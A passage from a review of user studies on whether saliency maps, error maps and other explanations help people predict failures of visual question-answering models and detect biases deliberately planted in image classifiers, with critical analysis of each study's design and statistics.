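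What people learned in failure prediction is less clear. Suppose the model answered correctly about rain for 90 per cent of the pictures and about the time for 30 per cent. Someone who knew only this could predict success for every rain question and failure for every time question, and would be right 80 per cent of the time without looking at the pictures. Knowing this would help people decide which questions not to ask, but it wouldn't help them find the ten wrong answers among 100 about rain.

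Other results also suggest that familiarity matters. In a shorter test without feedback, a VQA researcher predicted 80 per cent of the outcomes correctly, while a computer vision researcher who did not work on VQA predicted 60 per cent. These are only two people. In informal tests, experience with one VQA model carried over to another.

The way people train also affects how well they predict the model's answers. In one version of the output-prediction task, people trained on groups of 4 to 16 pictures that had all received the same answer from the model. During training, they guessed the answer correctly more often than people who saw single pictures (68.7 against 49.3 per cent), but they did worse when tested on single pictures (41.6 against 51.1 per cent). The groups made patterns easy to see, but these patterns were less useful for judging single pictures.

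### Confidence bars and maps made no clear difference

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested three aids: an unlabelled bar chart of the model's five highest probabilities, an attention map over the picture and the question, and a Grad-CAM map for the model's most probable answer.

None of the three aids made a statistically significant difference to how well people predicted the model's failures or outputs. This was true whether people saw the aid throughout and received feedback, saw it only during training with feedback, or saw it only in the test without feedback. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

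The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. According to the 2017 version, two people worked on each question in each condition, for a total of 14 people and 700 test predictions per condition. Even if the predictions were independent, the difference between two conditions would have a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The maps clearly did not help as much as feedback, but a benefit of two or three points could have gone undetected.

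### What automatic predictors found

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also trained software to predict the model's failures from different kinds of information. The first row of the table describes a simple threshold, and the others describe small neural networks.

| Information available to the predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probability of the top answer, or entropy | 60% |
| Five highest probabilities | 61.43% |
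| Features of the question and the picture | 65% |
| Features of the question and the Grad-CAM map | 73.14% |
| Probabilities of all 1,000 answers | 81% |

The predictors learned from about 81,000 examples, while people had 50, so the researchers warn against using the results to compare people with machines. The table is more useful for judging how much information each aid contained.

The bar charts contained very little information about whether the model would answer correctly. A network trained on the five highest probabilities was only about three points more accurate than always predicting success, so people could hardly have gained much from seeing the same five numbers. Their failure to benefit is therefore weak evidence against confidence scores in general. The full list of probabilities was far more informative, perhaps because it also identifies the answers. For instance, a network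 can learn from it that "2" is often a wrong answer to a counting question, which can't be learned from unlabeled bars.

The Grad-CAM maps did seem to contain information about failures, because the predictor that used them was about eight points more accurate than the one that used features of the picture. How much the maps added is uncertain, since no predictor used the question alone. People who saw the maps may have been unable to find this information with so few examples, or they may already have learned it from the pictures and the feedback.

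### Why a well-placed map is misleading

In *Knowing What VQA Does Not*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with a newer model and investigated why maps did not help. Their model, a transformer (a network built from layers of attention), chose from 3,129 answers. The maps averaged all the attention to the picture in the model's last layer. People correctly predicted the model's success or failure 57.18 per cent of the time without maps and 56.87 per cent with them.

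Ray and colleagues compared each map with a record of human attention to find out how people were using the maps. Other researchers had earlier shown people blurred pictures and recorded which parts they uncovered to answer a question. Ray and colleagues divided each picture into 49 cells and calculated the rank correlation between the model's and the humans' attention, which they call relevance. It is 1 if both rank the cells in the same order and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

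People predicted that the model would be right more often when the relevance was higher. But the average relevance was 0.32 for right answers and 0.31 for wrong ones, so people could not use it to tell them apart. Relying on relevance makes sense if a model that finds the evidence usually interprets it correctly. In one example, the model was asked "What kind of truck is this?" Its attention covered the truck, but it answered "pickup" for a dump truck.

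Making the maps look more human did not solve the problem. Ray and colleagues trained a network to predict where people would look for each question. Its maps had a relevance of 0.57 for right answers and 0.54 for wrong ones, which would make them more convincing in both cases. The researchers had more success with the model's own attention. They chose the one of the transformer's 48 sets of attention weights whose relevance best matched correctness on a separate set of questions. Its relevance averaged 0.35 for right answers and 0.31 for wrong ones. The difference is statistically significant but probably too small for a person to see in a single map.

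### Adding a map of likely errors

Ray and colleagues then designed a second kind of heatmap, the error map, to warn people when the model might misinterpret the region it attends to. They trained another network to predict whether the VQA model would fail. This network took in the picture's features, the words of the question, the model's attention weights and its scores for every possible answer. It compressed each of these into 96 numbers and combined them to estimate the probability of failure. The researchers applied Grad-CAM to this network's failure score, so the error map marks the regions that raise the predicted chance of an error.

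A viewer sees the error map next to an attention map. If both highlight a truck, for example, the model is probably attending to the truck and getting it wrong. If the error map highlights the sky, the viewer has less reason to worry. On average, the relevance of error maps was 0.209 for right answers and 0.28 for wrong ones. This gap was larger than for any of the attention maps.

Separate groups of people tested error maps paired with the attention weights chosen by the search and error maps paired with the predictions of human attention. In the table, *d′* and *c* are approximate because they were calculated from each group's pooled results. As before, a positive *c* means that people were reluctant to predict an error.

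| What people saw | Overall accuracy | Successes predicted | Failures predicted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 57.18% | 64.02% | 49.31% | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Ordinary attention map | 56.87% | 63.16% | 49.56% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Selected attention and error map | 60.00% | 59.53% | 60.42% | 0.51 | −0.01 |
| Predicted human attention and error map | 60.13% | 65.21% | 55.06% | 0.52 | 0.13 |

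Both combinations seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. With selected attention, people predicted 11 more of every 100 failures than people without maps, but they also wrongly expected failure on four or five more of every 100 successes. With predicted human attention, people predicted fewer of the failures but did slightly better on the successes too.

The extra suspicion would matter if the model were more reliable. In the experiment, it got around half the answers wrong. If it had got 80 per cent right, the same behaviour from participants would give an overall accuracy of 61.1 per cent without maps, 59.7 per cent with selected attention and error maps, and 63.2 per cent with predicted human attention and error maps. All three are well below the 80 per cent that someone would score by always predicting success.

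The gains are also uncertain. Each group gave between 2,250 and 3,960 ratings, so a difference of three points between two groups has a margin of error of at least 2.3 points. The true margin is wider because five people judged each question and their ratings depended partly on its difficulty. The groups also judged different numbers of questions, and the published averages imply that the share of right answers ranged from about 47 to 54 per cent across groups.

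Even if the gains are real, they may come more from the failure predictor than from the heatmap. Ray and colleagues report that the predictor was right about 70 per cent of the time, so people who followed its predictions might have done considerably better than the 60 per cent achieved with error maps. No group saw the predicted probability of failure as a number, although *It Takes Two to Tango* had suggested showing people such a score, from the network that was 81 per cent accurate. Without a group that saw the number, it is hard to know whether turning a warning into a heatmap makes it more useful or mostly hides it.

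In the second combination, one heatmap predicted where a person would look, and the other came from a separate network trained to recognise failures. Neither showed the attention the VQA model had used to reach its answer. Ray and colleagues say they aimed for helpful maps rather than faithful ones. Their results therefore give little support to the idea that people detect errors by seeing how a model reasons.

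### Where the 30 per cent improvement comes from

The abstract of the same study mentions a much larger benefit, an expected 30 per cent improvement over existing methods. In the experiment, the better combination raised average accuracy by 3.3 points over ordinary attention maps, from 56.87 to 60.13 per cent.

The larger figure, 30 per cent, is the difference in estimated accuracy between the two displays. Ray and colleagues based the estimates on a helpfulness score they had devised for maps. For attention maps, the score is high when the maps are more relevant for right answers than for wrong ones. When people see both kinds of map, it is high when the error map overlaps the attention map more for wrong answers than for right ones. The questions in the user study had lower scores than the full test data, so the researchers plotted people's accuracy for sets of questions with different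 scores and used the graph to estimate how accurate people would be on questions with scores like those of the full data.

The average gain on the full data could well be larger than three points, but the graph is weak evidence for a gain of 30 per cent. People treat a relevant map as a sign of success, so their accuracy on any set of questions depends on how often relevance matches correctness. In a similar graph for attention maps alone, the researchers picked sets on which people had been more or less accurate and then calculated the maps' scores. This method makes a strong correlation almost inevitable. The correlation confirms that people judge by relevance, but not that they would gain 30 per cent on a new sample.

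A map can also get a high helpfulness score without explaining anything. Ray and colleagues tested a map with a bright patch in the middle, identical for every picture. It scored 2.35, while the model's ordinary attention maps scored 0.4. The fixed map does better because the model tends to be right when the important object is in the centre, where the patch is. But a person shown the same patch every time would learn nothing from it that they couldn't see in the picture.

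### Explanations that include text

Gains were larger when people saw written explanations as well as maps. Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, built a system that answers a question, highlights the evidence and writes a short justification. People guessed whether the system's answers were correct, and half of them were. The guesses were right 57.5 per cent of the time without an explanation, 61.5 per cent with a version of the system that produced only text, and 70.0 per cent with both text and a map. In a similar task with photographs of activities, such as mowing a lawn, people guessed correctly 51.5 per cent of the time without an explanation, 76.5 per cent with text alone and 80.5 per cent with both.

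This test was much easier than Chandrasekaran's, because people also saw the correct answer. The system's answer was hidden, but the justification often revealed it. Suppose the question is "Is the water calm?", the correct answer is "no", and the justification is that there are no waves. A reader can infer that the system wrongly answered "yes". Someone using the system to find out whether the water is calm wouldn't have the correct answer, and might find the same justification reassuring.

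It is also unclear how much the maps contributed, because nobody saw a map without text. The gain from text alone to text with a map was 8.5 points for questions and 4 points for activities, but the texts differed too. Human judges rated 45.1 per cent of the full system's justifications for VQA as at least as good as ones written by people, compared with 40.1 per cent for the text-only version, so better text could account for some of the gain. The map was generated after the answer, so it showed evidence for that answer rather than the attention used to produce it.

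Park and colleagues also looked at explanations for wrong answers. In one case the system wrongly identified an activity as vacuuming, highlighted an object that looked like a vacuum cleaner and wrote a matching justification. They present this as a sign that the explanations are consistent with the system's predictions. This consistency could make an error harder to detect for a person who doesn't know the correct answer.

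### Predictions with repeated feedback

In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour and colleagues hid the correct answer until people had made their prediction, then showed everyone that answer and the model's five most probable answers. The 90 participants, in six groups of 15, made 10,513 predictions in total. One group saw no explanations. The others saw attention over a grid; attention over whole objects; an interactive attention map; a set of boxes, labels and sentences about the picture; or everything together. The researchers left out yes-or-no and counting questions.

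All the groups that saw explanations predicted the model's success or failure better overall than the group that didn't. The improvement was statistically significant when the model was wrong (p < 0.0001) but not when it was right (p = 0.061). This is more favourable to explanations than Chandrasekaran's result.

The evidence is weaker than readers might infer from the small p value. The researchers used a chi-squared test, which treats each prediction as independent, but each person made more than 100 predictions on average. People made as many as they could in an hour, so the number varied widely, from an average of 275 for those without explanations to 56 for those with every explanation. More practice would help the group without explanations, while tiredness or boredom would hurt its performance.

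People becoming more suspicious of the model could also explain some of the improvement on wrong answers. An increase in overall accuracy doesn't rule this out, because suspicion also raises overall accuracy when the model is often wrong. Some of the explanations also included information that didn't come from the model. The boxes and object descriptions came from labels that people had written for the pictures, and the software used the model's attention to choose which ones to show.

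The group that saw every explanation was no more accurate than the other groups that saw explanations. In interviews, some people in that group said there was too much to take in or that the explanations contradicted each other.

In the interactive group, people first made a prediction from the model's attention map and saw the result. They then drew a new map, which the software used to strengthen some parts of the picture and weaken others before the model answered again. This showed people whether attention to a different region would change the answer, which an ordinary map can't show. They became more confident in their predictions than the other groups that received explanations, but were less accurate on average. Alipour and colleagues suggest that several rounds of drawing might work better than one.

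People also rated how helpful each explanation was before they made a prediction. Higher ratings went with more accurate predictions when the model was right, but with less accurate ones when it was wrong. The researchers conclude that the explanations people found most helpful were more misleading when the model was wrong. One would expect this if people like maps that highlight the relevant object and take them as a sign that the model is right. A developer who chose explanations by their ratings could end up with the ones that best conceal errors.

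### Other ways in which maps can help

Maps may be better at teaching people what a model is generally good at. In *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (2020), people ranked four types of question by how well they thought a model handled them. With attention maps, their rankings came closer to the model's actual performance and improved faster. The benefit was greater for a newer model whose maps included whole objects. Someone who knows a model is bad at one type of question can be more careful with its answers to that type. But a correct ranking doesn't show which answers are wrong within a type the model usually gets right.

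Explanations can also help people who can't see the image. In *Can You Explain That?*, Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019) tested this with a game in which a VQA model chose a secret image and people tried to identify it by asking the model questions. People identified the image more often when the model explained its answers with visual evidence or text. Even a few correct explanations helped when most of the answers were wrong.

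In this game, an explanation gives the player extra information about the secret image. A player who receives a wrong answer about the colour of a car might still learn from the explanation that the image contains a car. That could improve the player's guess without helping them recognise that the answer is wrong. Explanations that people rated as incorrect or unhelpful could leave them worse off than no explanation.

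Some maps also convey a model's reasoning better than others. *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning* (2020) tested whether people could work out a question from the map. The questions were about relations between coloured shapes, such as which shape is furthest from the pink square. People identified the three test questions 44, 14 and 30 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM, compared with 76, 55 and 48.3 per cent with Taylor-CAM, a method that shows which regions jointly influence the answer.

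Grad-CAM did worst on the question about the furthest shape. It highlights important regions one by one, and two shapes that are both far from the pink square may be close to each other, which can make the question seem to be about closeness. People identified the questions more often with Taylor-CAM, but they still failed about half the time on two of the three. Better maps of relations could in principle reveal that a model has misunderstood a question, because a viewer could compare the question the model seems to be answering with the one it received. This experiment did not test that, and it had no group without maps.

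### Current vision-language models

In the experiments by Chandrasekaran, Park, Alipour, Ray and their colleagues, people used saliency maps to predict the failures of models from 2021 or earlier, which picked an answer from a fixed list. Current vision-language models are far more capable and make different mistakes, so the exact percentages are unlikely to apply to them. The reason for the disappointing results may still apply, because newer models also often attend to the right region when their answer is wrong.

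More recent user studies have tested other kinds of display. In *IKIWISI*, Islam, Reza and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people to judge how reliably vision-language models recognise objects in videos. The display is a grid with a row for each object and a column for each moment in the video. Cells are green where the model reported the object and red where it did not. People look for suspicious patterns, such as an object that vanishes for one frame and then returns, and check those moments in the video. They can also add an object they know is absent to see whether the model reports it.

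People's ratings of the models correlated with measured accuracy, and people needed to check only a small fraction of the cells. The grid shows the model's answers but not which parts of the picture influenced them, so the study does not test saliency maps. It also had people judge a model as a whole. Still, it relied on people's ability to notice habits across many answers, which helped participants in Chandrasekaran's experiment.

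Automatic failure predictors also exist for newer models. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal activations of four vision-language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The questions required both recognising something in a picture and knowing a fact about it. The classifiers could predict to some extent whether an answer would be right before the model began generating it. Activations from the end of the prompt predicted correctness better than activations from the picture, which were better for predicting whether the model would recognise what the picture showed.

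The researchers also tested where each error arose. In one example, a model answered that an insect in a photograph was native to the East Coast of North America. In response to a separate question, it correctly identified the insect as a pale tussock moth, which is native to Europe and Asia. A saliency map that highlighted the moth would mark the right part of the image, but it would not show whether the model had learned where the species lives.

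## Experiments with deliberately biased models

Saliency maps may be better suited to finding a bias than a single wrong answer, because a bias affects many pictures and a viewer has many chances to notice it. In Colin and colleagues' experiment, for instance, maps helped people predict the outputs of a classifier that used the background to distinguish huskies from wolves. But people can predict a classifier's outputs without deciding that anything is wrong with it. Someone inspecting a new model has to decide whether it is biased, usually without knowing which feature to worry about.

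### Planting a bias and checking that the model learned it

Researchers train models with known biases so that they can tell whether people judge those models correctly. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate children's age group from hand X-rays. They added a hospital tag only to the training images of children who had not reached puberty. The tag is medically unrelated to age, but a network can use it to label those images correctly.

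Adding the tag is not enough, because a network may ignore it. The researchers therefore took images without a tag that the network did not assign to the pre-puberty group, added the tag, and counted how many changed to that group. They call the result the spurious score:

$$S = P\big(f(x + \text{tag}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's label for image *x*, and *j* is the class that goes with the tag. If the label switches to pre-puberty for 180 of 200 images, the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a network as biased if its score was above 0.85 for a planted feature, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and feature they tested.

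In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on birds pasted onto skies and dogs pasted onto bamboo forests, then tested it on the backgrounds alone. The network gave the label that matched the background 97 per cent of the time.

Both checks can be done without a saliency map, but someone has to suspect the feature first. A map would be most useful to someone who has not yet thought of the tag.

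Four conditions vary between the experiments and help explain why their results differ:

- whether people already suspect the feature
- whether the feature has its own place in the image, as a tag does and an animal's colour does not
- whether the feature appears in the images people see
- whether the experiment includes unbiased models, so that researchers can count false alarms

### Snow behind the wolves

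In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. They saw ten pictures with the classifier's labels. Eight labels were right, but a husky in snow was labeled "wolf" and a wolf without snow was labeled "husky". The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME maps and answered the questions again.

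Before seeing the maps, 10 of the 27 participants trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might use. After seeing them, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. This is one of the most favourable results for saliency maps in experiments with people.

The change was large enough that the maps probably caused some of it, but the experiment can't show how much, because nobody answered the questions a second time without maps. Hearing the same question twice about the same ten pictures is itself a hint, and a second look may lead people to compare the two errors and notice their backgrounds. A careful student could also find the pattern without a map, as nearly half the group did, because half the pictures contained snow and the model's label matched the presence or absence of snow in all ten.

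The students also judged only one classifier, a bad one, so a student who became suspicious of any classifier after seeing its maps would have counted as a success. The mentions of snow are better evidence than the loss of trust, because general suspicion would not lead people to name the right feature. Even before seeing the maps, 17 students distrusted the classifier but only 12 mentioned snow, so at least five distrusted it for some other reason.

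*LIMEtree* (2020) raises a different objection, to the way LIME hides patches of the picture. If LIME fills a patch of snow with the patch's average colour, the patch becomes off-white and still looks like snow. The classifier's output may then hardly change, so LIME will underestimate the snow's importance. Ribeiro's classifier did follow the snow, as its labels for the 60 further pictures had already shown without LIME. But the same flaw could hide a bias from someone who had only the map.

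### Captions on pictures of taxis and cucumbers

In the next experiment, the researchers told participants which feature to suspect. For *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Been Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues wrote captions at the bottom of pictures of zebras, taxis and cucumbers. They trained one network on pictures whose captions all matched, and others on pictures with some or all of the captions replaced by random words.

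The researchers tested each network on pictures without captions to find out what it had learned. A drop in accuracy meant that the network had been relying on the caption rather than the picture. The networks classified taxis mainly from the picture, even when every caption in training had been correct. For cucumbers, some networks relied more on the caption and others on the picture. Researchers therefore have to check that a model actually uses the feature they planted.

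Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then judged one of two networks, one trained with perfect captions and the other with entirely random ones. In each task they saw four pictures of one class with saliency maps made with Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad. They rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network, each on a ten-point scale.

People using the maps correctly identified whether the image or the caption mattered more to the network only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference or picked the wrong one. For example, they wrongly thought that the caption mattered more for taxis when the network was trained on perfect captions. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one of the two kinds of map led people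 to the right answer, the other did not.

The conditions were very favorable, since the caption had its own place, it appeared in the pictures, and the question mentioned it. People may have struggled because they had to judge which of two things influenced the network more. A map with heat on both the taxi and the word shows that both had some influence, but the viewer has to add up two patches of different size and brightness to decide which had more. The experiment did not test the easier task of noticing that a network uses a caption at all.

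*Visual-TCAV* (2024) describes a similar test with pictures of taxis and cucumbers. The judge identified the more important feature 71.67 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM maps and 65.83 per cent with Integrated Gradients. The judge was probably a language model, since the paper prints the prompts and contrasts its test with the earlier one on human subjects. The scores suggest that maps can contain some information about which feature matters more, but don't show that people can extract it.

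### Deciding whether a model is ready to sell

Models can have faults other than bias. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) sorted faults by where they arise. The training data may contain a spurious correlation or wrong labels, the network's weights may be damaged, or the network may receive images of a kind it never saw in training.

In one experiment, 54 people, most of them with some experience of machine learning, acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with a ResNet-50 network's labels and saliency maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the network was ready for customers. One version of the network was sound. Another had learned to recognise each of ten breeds by its background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees and a blue sky for the chihuahua. In the remaining conditions, the network had been trained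 on random labels, had random weights in its final layer, or was shown breeds it had never learned.

People firmly rejected the network trained on random labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2. They mostly cited the wrong labels as their reason and rarely mentioned the maps. The same was true of the network with a damaged final layer and the one that received unfamiliar breeds. Someone who knows what a beagle looks like can tell without a map that the label "pug" is wrong. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that people might rely more on maps in a task where they have no prior knowledge.

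The background bias is a better test of the maps because participants saw dogs on the same backgrounds as in training, where the labels would usually have been right. The table shows the average ratings.

| Kind of map | Sound network | Network that used backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, people rated the biased network at least one and a half points lower than the sound one. With every kind of map, most people said the biased network's map had not highlighted the part of the picture they expected. These results are better than the abstract's conclusion that people failed to identify defective models using the maps. With Integrated Gradients, however, people rated the biased network slightly higher than the sound one.

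The study describes no group without maps, so something other than the maps may have caused the lower ratings. Someone who sees dogs pasted onto waterfalls and motorways, with the same background for every dog of a breed, might become suspicious without any map. The ratings also measure detection only indirectly, because a person can find the bias, not mind it, and still rate the model highly. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in its pilot studies judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

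### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues examined what happens when viewers of saliency maps do not know what to look for. They planted the hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a background blur in their images, which were X-rays of hands and knees and pictures of dogs. They made the maps with gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation.

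Before testing people, they compared maps by structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 when they are identical. They treated values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. For each planted feature, they also drew an ideal map that highlighted only that feature. The table shows the results for SmoothGrad.

| Maps compared | Hands, tag | Hands, blur | Dogs, tag | Dogs, blur |
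|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased network and ideal map, feature in the image | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Normal network and ideal map, feature in the image | 0.53 | – | 0.73 | – |
| Biased and normal networks, feature in the image | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Biased and normal networks, feature not in the image | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The first row shows how well the maps reveal a bias to someone who knows where to look. The maps highlighted the tag fairly well and the blur badly. Even a map that highlighted a blurred background perfectly would be ambiguous, because it would look the same whether the network was using the blur or the things in the background.

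The second row shows that networks that did not use the tag still produced maps resembling the ideal map for a biased network. For dogs, the match was almost as close as for the biased networks (0.73 against 0.76), and with plain gradients it was closer (0.76 against 0.71). Tags have sharp, high-contrast edges, which the maps may highlight whether or not the tag affects the label. A viewer who took a highlighted tag as proof of bias would often wrongly conclude that a model was biased.

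Guided backpropagation, which failed the randomisation test, is the clearest example of the risk in testing only biased networks. It would have ranked first in such a study because it highlighted the tag on hand X-rays better than any other method, with a score of 0.81. But it also gave the strongest false signs of bias, with a score of 0.61 for normal networks.

The last row represents an inspector who happens to see only images without the feature. A map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, so the inspector would have to notice something odd about the rest of the map. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps show nothing odd for the tag or the stripe. Their results support this less clearly, since 0.39 counts as weak similarity on their own scale. The maps of biased and normal networks looked different, but the bias may not be the reason. Two normal networks that start training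 from different random weights might produce maps that differ just as much, and the study does not report that comparison.

### People who do not know what to look for

The same study then tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale as in 2020. The study improved on the earlier design by including a group that saw only the network's predictions and by warning only half of the participants about possible spurious features.

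Besides SmoothGrad maps, the study tested two kinds of explanation without heatmaps. Concept scores, made with TCAV, estimate how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as tags, that the user defines with example pictures. Influential examples are the training pictures that most affected the network's performance on a given picture. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | No warning, normal network | No warning, biased network | Warning, normal network | Warning, biased network |
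|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that people who were not warned never clearly rejected a biased network, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who were warned, only people shown concept scores did so. On this reading, SmoothGrad maps failed even when people knew there might be a problem.

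The SmoothGrad maps seem to have made some people less willing to recommend the biased network. In the table, without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave both networks a median rating of 4, while people with SmoothGrad maps gave the normal network a 4 and the biased one a 3. The study reports the lower rating of the biased network as statistically significant. General suspicion would not explain that lower rating, because the median for the normal network did not fall. However, a 3 is the middle of the scale, so a company that followed these ratings would have no clear reason to hold the biased model back. Medians on a five-point scale are also too coarse to show how many people noticed the bias.

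Among people who received no warning, influential examples also lowered the biased network's median rating from 4 to 3. They lowered the normal network's median to 3 as well, so people with this aid did not tell the two networks apart. If the study had omitted the normal network, the biased network's lower rating would have looked like a success.

Concept scores did best, but they can only test for features that someone already suspects. The method can score hospital tags only after someone has thought to collect pictures of them. When the researchers left the planted feature out of the concepts they tested, the scores for the remaining concepts did not reveal the bias.

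### Differences that software can find

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that saliency maps often do contain signs of an unknown bias, and criticized the similarity measure instead. When they replaced the maps with pure noise, the noise still scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal map, where 1 is a perfect score. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the result depends on how researchers prepare the maps. A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing what a useless map would score in the same setting.

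Cardozo and colleagues instead trained a second network to look at an explanation and decide whether it came from a biased or an unbiased model. The Explainer Divergence Score is the share of correct decisions, so 50 per cent means that the explanations are useless for this purpose. The reasoning comes from information theory. If the second network were ideal, its average loss, measured in bits, would be

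$$\ell = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_{\text{biased}}, P_{\text{unbiased}})$$

The last term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. It is 0 when biased and unbiased models produce the same distribution of maps and 1 when they never produce the same map. In practice, the researchers used accuracy because their networks were rarely good enough for the formula to hold. When they replaced the maps with pure noise, accuracy fell to 51.2 per cent, as expected.

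For the main experiment they used two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The planted feature was a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or noise over the whole image. For each feature they trained 100 biased and 100 unbiased models, used the maps from 70 of each to train the second network, and tested it on maps from the other 30 of each. The table shows its accuracy with Integrated Gradients maps. The "hardest images" columns cover images that lacked the planted feature and belonged to classes unconnected with it.

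| Planted feature | dSprites, all images | dSprites, hardest images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, hardest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

A model that has learned to associate a stripe with one shape produces slightly different maps even for the hardest images, which show other shapes without a stripe. On 3dshapes, the second network detected this difference almost every time. It was not trained on maps from the models it was tested on, so it can't have memorised them.

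The second network's success is good evidence against the claim that maps contain no trace of a bias when the feature is absent, but weaker evidence against the claim that people can't find the bias. The network was trained on maps from 140 models, labelled as biased or unbiased, and tested on the same planted feature, so it wasn't detecting an unknown bias. An inspector usually has one model and no labelled collection of biased ones.

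Cardozo and colleagues ran no experiment with people, and they acknowledge that the maps for the hardest images show no obvious sign that a person could use. Their result resembles the one for vision-language models, where a classifier trained on every layer of attention could predict errors that the shape of the attention did not reveal. This is a reason to build tools that analyze maps automatically, but someone who already knows which feature to train such a tool on could also add that feature to some images and see whether the model's labels change.

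### When several features share one place

A saliency map can show whether a model relies on a tag or a hand, because they are in different places, but not whether it relies on an animal's colour or its shape, because the map would highlight the animal in both cases. Sixt and colleagues designed their experiment around this problem. They did not test saliency maps, but one of the methods they tested also highlights regions of the image and has the same weakness.

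The researchers invented two animals, each made of eight blocks. A "Peeky" has one pair of legs pulled inwards, and a "Stretchy" has them pushed outwards. In a few images the legs are in between. In those images, the researchers made Stretchies more likely to be red and Peekies more likely to be blue, so that colour would help the network tell them apart. They also linked the shape of the blocks to the type of animal, but left the background colour and the animal's posture unrelated to it.

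Because the images are synthetic, the researchers could change one feature at a time and see whether the network's answer changed. Moving the legs changed it in 41.7 per cent of cases, changing the colour in 7.1 per cent, the block shape in 3.9 per cent and the background in 2.6 per cent. The rates for block shape and background were close, but changing the shape tended to push the answer in a consistent direction, while changing the background had a random effect. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as using a feature, even when they have complete control over the images.

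In the main experiment, people recruited online watched training videos and then judged whether each of five features was relevant to the network. The analysis covers 192 people, each of whom saw one of three displays:

- a grid of 50 images sorted into five columns by the network's score, from "very certain" of one animal to "very certain" of the other, with no further explanation
- counterfactuals, which are altered versions of an image that show what would make the network more inclined towards one animal or the other
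- automatically discovered concepts, shown as rows of example images with the relevant regions highlighted

| Share of correct judgements | Sorted images | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
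| Overall | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Participants shown highlighted concepts did worse than random guessing. They missed most of the features the network used, and about four in five wrongly said the background was relevant. Their written answers partly explain why. One participant expected the highlighting to pick out the legs and part of the spine, but it always covered at least the whole animal. Another saw rows with only the animal highlighted and couldn't tell whether colour, shape or rotation was the reason. A saliency map centred on the animal wouldn't show which of these mattered either.

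Counterfactuals can show a colour changing while the shape stays the same, and they helped people find the colour bias. But they produced more false alarms about the background than the sorted images did (21 per cent compared with 4 per cent). The counterfactuals contained faint changes in background colour, and 12 people who noticed them concluded that the background mattered. Overall, the difference between counterfactuals and sorted images was not statistically significant.

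The sorted images are a demanding comparison for any explanation, because they take almost no effort to produce and need only the network's scores. But they have a weakness that maps might make up for. People often expected a relevant feature to separate the two animals perfectly, so when they saw both blue Stretchies and blue Peekies, they concluded that colour was irrelevant. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias, whichever display they saw. The snow in Ribeiro and colleagues' ten pictures was much easier to find, because the classifier labelled every picture according to whether it contained snow.

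## Biases found in real models and reports from developers

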